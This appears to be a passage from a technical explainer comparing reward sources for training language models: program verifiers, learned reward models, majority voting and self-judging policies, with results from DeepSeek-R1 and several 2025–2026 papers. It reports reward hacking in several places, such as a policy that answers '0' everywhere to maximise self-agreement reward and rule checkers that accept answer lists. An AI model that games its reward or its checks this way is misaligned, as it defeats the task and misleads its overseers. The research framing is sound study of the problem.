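A program works well in place of a reward model if it accepts nearly every right answer and rejects nearly every wrong one. A policy can also judge its own answers, but the clearest success involved training the policy on preferences. When the only reward was agreement among the policy's own answers, training improved the policy for a while and then often ruined it.

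### Where DeepSeek-R1 used programs and where it kept reward models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely on verifiable rewards. One reward came from a program that checked final answers or ran code on test cases. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

The policy wrote 16 answers to each question and learned by GRPO, which turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_{16}$ into a relative score for each answer:

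$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four answers receive a reward of one and twelve receive zero, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, every score is zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

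DeepSeek left neural reward models out of this training because of the risk of reward hacking, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed languages and was weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore trained two reward models to cover general tasks. The helpfulness model, which scored only the final answer, was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall. The safety model, which scored the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe.

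The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained against programs for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many. So for DeepSeek, the main advantage of a program was that the policy could train against it for much longer.

### A program can also be a bad proxy

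Many questions have known answers, but a simple program can't reliably check responses against them. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4% across a wider range of subjects.

They compared a rule with a learned verifier on two large sets of questions, one from school mathematics and the other from college exams in at least 48 subjects. The rule accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer. The verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, judged whether the end of the policy's solution matched the reference answer. They trained it on 160,000 judgements by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The policy started from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 43.4% on the mathematics questions and 15.0% on the others before training.

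| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, learned | Other subjects, rule | Other subjects, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 62.1% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 61.4% | 64.8% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training with the learned verifier improved the policies, apart from one small dip. With the rule, accuracy in mathematics rose and then fell sharply, and accuracy in the other subjects fell back almost to its starting level.

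Su and colleagues don't explain the decline. The rule rejects a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and it accepts a wrong answer that contains the reference. If the reference answer is "May", an answer that lists every month passes. A policy that trains for long enough may find such answers, which would make the decline ordinary overoptimisation with a program as the proxy. The experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training, because both increased together.

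The final evaluation favours the learned verifier because the 72-billion-parameter model used to train it also graded the policies. But that model agreed closely with GPT-4o, so the grading probably doesn't explain gaps of 13 and 18 points.

The verifier replaces the matching rule, but people still have to write a reference answer for every question. Having that answer makes checking a response much easier than judging a summary of the bridge story.

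These experiments provide a rare measurement of how much training a judge improves the finished policy. In mathematics, with one learning algorithm and yes-or-no rewards, the policy scored 57.2% with the rule, 58.8% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.5% with the trained one and 62.7% with an untrained 72-billion-parameter judge. Training the small judge therefore raised the policy's score by 3.7 points, to about the same score as with an untrained judge ten times its size.

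The trained judge also saves compute if the run is long enough. Labelling an answer with the large judge and training the small one on it takes about 186 billion operations per token, using the usual estimates of 2 operations per parameter to run a model and 6 to train it. Scoring each later rollout with the small judge takes about 130 billion fewer operations per token than with the large one. If all the texts have the same length, these savings make up for the compute used on 160,000 judgements after about 230,000 rollouts. A run on 100,000 questions with four answers to each has 400,000 rollouts. A reward model can therefore be worth training even when it contains no information that a larger prompted judge lacks.

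### When demonstrations leave little for the reward to add

Even a program that grades perfectly may add little if the policy has already learned from good demonstrations. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tested this on 1,877 synthetic problems about failed training jobs. In each problem, a model received a configuration and log extracts, and had to name the fault and correct the settings. A program graded each part of the answer separately.

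They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,200 perfect demonstrations, then ran 60 steps of GRPO with the program as the reward. The table gives the average score out of 100 on difficult problems and on problems with unfamiliar wording and variants.

| Training | Difficult problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
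| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

On the categories chosen in advance for the main test, using GRPO after demonstrations added 0.22 points on difficult problems (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar variants, where the interval just excluded zero.

The policy wasn't close to a perfect score, but Sagtani and Garg think its remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to correct. On 95 of the 160 difficult problems that the policy hadn't mastered, three attempts all earned the same score, which gives GRPO no signal.

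In this experiment the program is the gold reward, so a reward model trained to imitate it would probably have added nothing useful either. But Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this setting, a short training run of a small model with perfect demonstrations. They say that a larger model, a longer run or worse demonstrations could change it a lot.

### Majority vote as the reward

Majority voting also removes the need for known answers. The policy answers each question many times, and each response earns a reward of one if its final answer matches the most common one and zero otherwise. This requires no reward model, which saves the compute to run one.

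*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards one, whether the answer is right or wrong. The method is therefore a form of sharpening, applied to final answers rather than whole texts. Suppose a policy is right 45% of the time, and its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. If training on one question doesn't affect the others, voting can raise the policy's accuracy to at most 60%.

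Voting also creates a feedback loop. Suppose the policy is asked when the detour in the bridge story begins. The correct answer is May, but the policy answers May only 40% of the time and June the other 60%. With 15 votes, June wins 79% of the time, so training usually makes June more likely. Once the policy answers May only 20% of the time, May wins the 15-vote majority 0.4% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers, and predicts before training which questions don't yet have a settled winner.

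A wrong vote on one question may do less harm when the policy trains on many questions at once. All the questions update the same parameters, so errors that push those parameters in different directions can partly cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch share a component that would not cancel. It also notes that researchers still disagree about when training without labels works.

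In long runs, a policy's answers can agree more without becoming more accurate. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems, with either majority votes or the true answers as the reward. The model's answers came to agree much faster with votes than with true answers, and accuracy under voting levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had neared its limit. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a worse outcome, in which accuracy on held-out tests peaked and later collapsed at about the time that the policy's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped.

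*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a policy. After 846 training steps on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gave "0" as its final answer to quite different questions and earned the full reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0.

The theorem about the most likely answer doesn't predict this, because it applies to one question at a time and 0 is an unlikely first guess for the amount of sugar. But always answering 0 across many questions guarantees agreement without solving any of them. Grading against the true answers would never reward this strategy, and a reward model trained on preferences probably wouldn't either.

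*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards based only on the model's own outputs. All of them eventually failed, whatever the settings. They gave quick gains when the model's confidence matched its correctness, and the paper still recommends them for adapting a model to a particular set of problems. How soon a model collapses under these rewards also indicates how much it could gain from reinforcement learning. The paper gives preliminary evidence that rewards based on tasks where checking is easier than solving may be more promising.

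A developer can stop training before the collapse, but can't detect it from the training reward, which keeps rising. Detecting the collapse takes some questions with known answers, so even this method needs some labels, though far fewer than a full training set would.

### Training one network to answer and to judge

A policy can judge whole answers instead of counting votes. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the ones it scored highly. The updated model then repeats the process. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers found the model's judging could lag behind its writing, which stalled progress. Those researchers had the model also evaluate its own judgements.

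Lu and colleagues argue that a self-judging model needs preference labels from outside. Their method trains one network on three kinds of task in the same batches. On mathematics and code, a program supplies the reward. On sets of answers that people or AI systems have already ranked, the network writes a score for each answer, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

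$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four answers form six pairs, so getting five pairs right earns 0.67. For each open-ended instruction, the network writes eight answers and scores them together, and these scores become the rewards. Training excludes open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the network can learn to judge before its scores are used as rewards.

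Lu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO using a separate reward model that also wrote out its scores. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges how well a model follows instructions, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate reward model | AlpacaEval, one network | Mathematics, separate reward model | Mathematics, one network |
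|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

The single network followed instructions better in all four cases, but mathematics improved clearly only in the first case. The Llama model needed the extra reasoning training beforehand because reinforcement learning on the original version was unstable and its performance collapsed.

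The method avoids keeping a second network in memory and running a separate training stage, but it still needs preference labels. Trained without them, the network scored 62.4 on RewardBench, only slightly above the untrained model's 57.2. Trained with preference labels and open-ended instructions but no reasoning problems, it scored 84.7. This pipeline therefore still counts as having a reward model, as DeepSeek-V4's does.

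Lu and colleagues also report that their network became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench against the reward model's 83.6. But the network with that score was trained on a different mixture, without open-ended instructions, and scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so the best judge and the best policy in the experiment were different models.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) gets its judging examples from a program. In ordinary training on verifiable rewards, the developer throws away each rollout after one update. *SPARK* reuses the rollouts as exercises in which the policy judges whether an answer is correct, chooses the better of two answers, or repairs a wrong one. These exercises need no new labels because the program has already checked the answers.

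The full method reportedly raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text by 9.7 points on seven mathematical tests, from 49.1 before this training to 58.8. Training on the program's rewards alone raised the average to 55.2, so judging and repairing added 3.6 points. Part of that addition seems to come from letting the model check and revise its work when it answers, since the policy trained only on the program's rewards reached 56.6 with the same kind of checking.

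The untrained model's score fell from 49.1 to 39.9 when it checked its own answers, because it often misjudged them. A policy needs to learn to judge before it can reliably check its own work. Learning to solve problems provided part of that ability, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Training on the program's rewards alone produced 8.0 points of the full method's 12.1-point gain on tests of judging.

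Liu and colleagues say that a pipeline with a separate reward model uses about twice the GPU resources. This seems high for arithmetic operations, since training and running the reward model took only 24% of the total in the earlier account. But a second network also takes up memory, and the policy may have to wait for its scores. The two pipelines also aren't fully comparable, because a program supplies all of the rewards for problem-solving during training. The method therefore shows how to get a judge from verifiable problems, but not how to train on the bridge story without a reward model.

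Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried a version of this method on Python programming and found no lasting benefit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 311 problems in two ways. One used the results of running the model's code as the only reward, and the other added exercises in comparing and repairing programs. Both updated the same small set of weights added to the model.

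After five rounds, the model trained with the extra exercises solved 77.1% of a separate set of programming problems in one attempt. The model trained without them solved 79.6%, the same as the starting model. The KL divergence from the starting model was 34 times as large with the exercises, even though that run had a stronger KL penalty. In the sixth round, the model trained with the exercises reached its highest success rate on training problems but still solved fewer of the separate problems than the starting model.

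The separate set had only 164 problems and each run used a single random seed, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. The difference in divergence is harder to dismiss. Batjargal and Tomuro weighted the exercises almost entirely toward repairing code and very little toward comparing programs, so their result is better evidence about the risk of training one set of weights for several jobs than about whether judging helps.

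### A fixed target can go stale

A separate reward model stays the same while the policy changes. It may wrongly score the answer "June" above the correct answer, "May", but its score for "June" doesn't rise when the policy writes "June" more often. Majority voting rewards whichever answer the policy gives most often, so training reinforces a mistake once it becomes the most common answer.

This stability doesn't prevent overoptimisation, since policies learned to exploit the fixed reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It also doesn't require a trained reward model. In Motwani and colleagues' story-writing runs, the fixed judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. *From the Inside Out* compares majority votes with true answers, but true answers are correct as well as fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of stability.

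Lu and colleagues object that a fixed reward model eventually limits the policy, a problem they call "competence mismatch". The policy improves during training and writes subtler answers, while the reward model stays the same. Pan and colleagues add that the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and that small changes in wording can change its scores a lot.

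The single network's better results are consistent with competence mismatch, but they don't prove it. The network also trained on the ranked answers, which the policy in the comparison never saw, so it may have done better because it had more data. To separate the two explanations, one could freeze a copy of the single network's judge partway through training and see whether the policy stops improving.

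A fixed judge can also stay useful for a long time when its task is easy. Su and colleagues' verifier never changed during policy training, and the policies kept improving up to 100,000 questions. This is probably because the verifier only had to check whether an answer matched the reference answer, however good the policy became.

Iterated RLHF is a compromise, because it keeps the reward model fixed within each round and retrains it afterwards. This requires the retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid, though retraining costs little compared with human labels.

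### Do separate judges make separate mistakes?

If a policy wrongly puts the start of the detour in June, it will probably approve a summary that does the same. A separate reward model can catch the error only if it doesn't make the same one. Pan and colleagues note that AI judges also tend to rate their own outputs above others, which would lead a policy to overrate its own style.

Using a different judge may help less than expected. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether news summaries were supported by their source articles and compared the verdicts with human labels. The models were right 70 to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries.

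Two judges with this accuracy and unrelated errors would agree only about 60% of the time. To agree on 89%, they must both have been wrong on between 20 and 25% of the summaries, which is most of their errors. These models come from different companies, and a reward model that starts from the same base model as the policy may share even more of its mistakes. (Human annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels.)

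Training on human judgements seems to help. A smaller model trained on labels for this task correlated at 0.59 with the human verdicts, while none of the prompted models exceeded 0.50. Gehrmann suggests that quirks in the labels may explain part of the difference, since only the trained model could have learned them.

The advantage isn't universal. Gehrmann also tested a three-year-old translation evaluator with 550 million parameters on difficult pairs of translations. For English-to-Chinese translations, it chose the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, it did so only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

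No experiment has yet trained policies against two equally accurate judges, one that shares most of the policy's mistakes and one that shares few. So the argument for using a judge whose errors are independent of the policy's rests mainly on how judges perform in tests.

### A judge that others can test and reuse

A developer can test a separate reward model before using it and return to the same version if something goes wrong. When the policy judges itself, every update can change how it judges answers. DeepSeek took care over the length of preferred and rejected answers, which a developer can check before policy training begins.

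Such tests can still be misleading, as held-out accuracy was in the story and video experiments, so a developer also has to audit the policies trained with the reward model.

Programs need auditing too, though their faults can be easier to find. In an early version of Sagtani and Garg's benchmark, information in the prompts revealed the answers, and a simple keyword search got a perfect score. After they removed the leaks, the same search scored 29.6%. A policy in training would probably have learned the shortcut.

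Su and colleagues' verifier shows that a reward model can also be useful beyond its training data. They used it with three reinforcement-learning algorithms and on two new sets of questions. With 30,000 training questions from each set, policies trained with the verifier scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for those trained with the matching rule. Several training runs can therefore share one reward model, so it takes up less of each run's budget.

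Gehrmann points out that reward models for general assistants are harder to share. They have to reflect an organisation's own rules, such as which requests to refuse, and another organisation may want different ones. A verifier that compares an answer with a reference doesn't depend on such rules. So the most reusable reward models may be those for tasks where a program or a prompted judge comes closest to replacing them.

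### What developers report using

For R1, DeepSeek used separate reward models on tasks that are hard to verify. By *DeepSeek-V4*, it had replaced them with a policy that judges its own answers. DeepSeek still trained the policy to judge, so the policy took over the reward model's function.

Other developers have used a reward model even in mathematics. Su and colleagues report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in developing its 2025 model Kimi k1.5, trained a reward model on about 800,000 examples to compare mathematical answers with references. This makes sense where correct answers can take many forms and a simple rule would reject some of them.

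Rubrics, or written criteria, have also become popular among researchers. Gehrmann describes them as a way to reward several specific qualities instead of a single general preference. For the bridge story, the criteria might be that a summary gives the vote, the length of the closure and the month of the detour. Someone still has to write the criteria. A prompted judge, a trained reward model or the policy can then apply them, so a developer who uses a rubric may still train a reward model.

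These accounts come from two Chinese companies, so we can't infer from them what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do today. OpenAI's detailed figures for InstructGPT date from 2022, before training on verifiable rewards became common.
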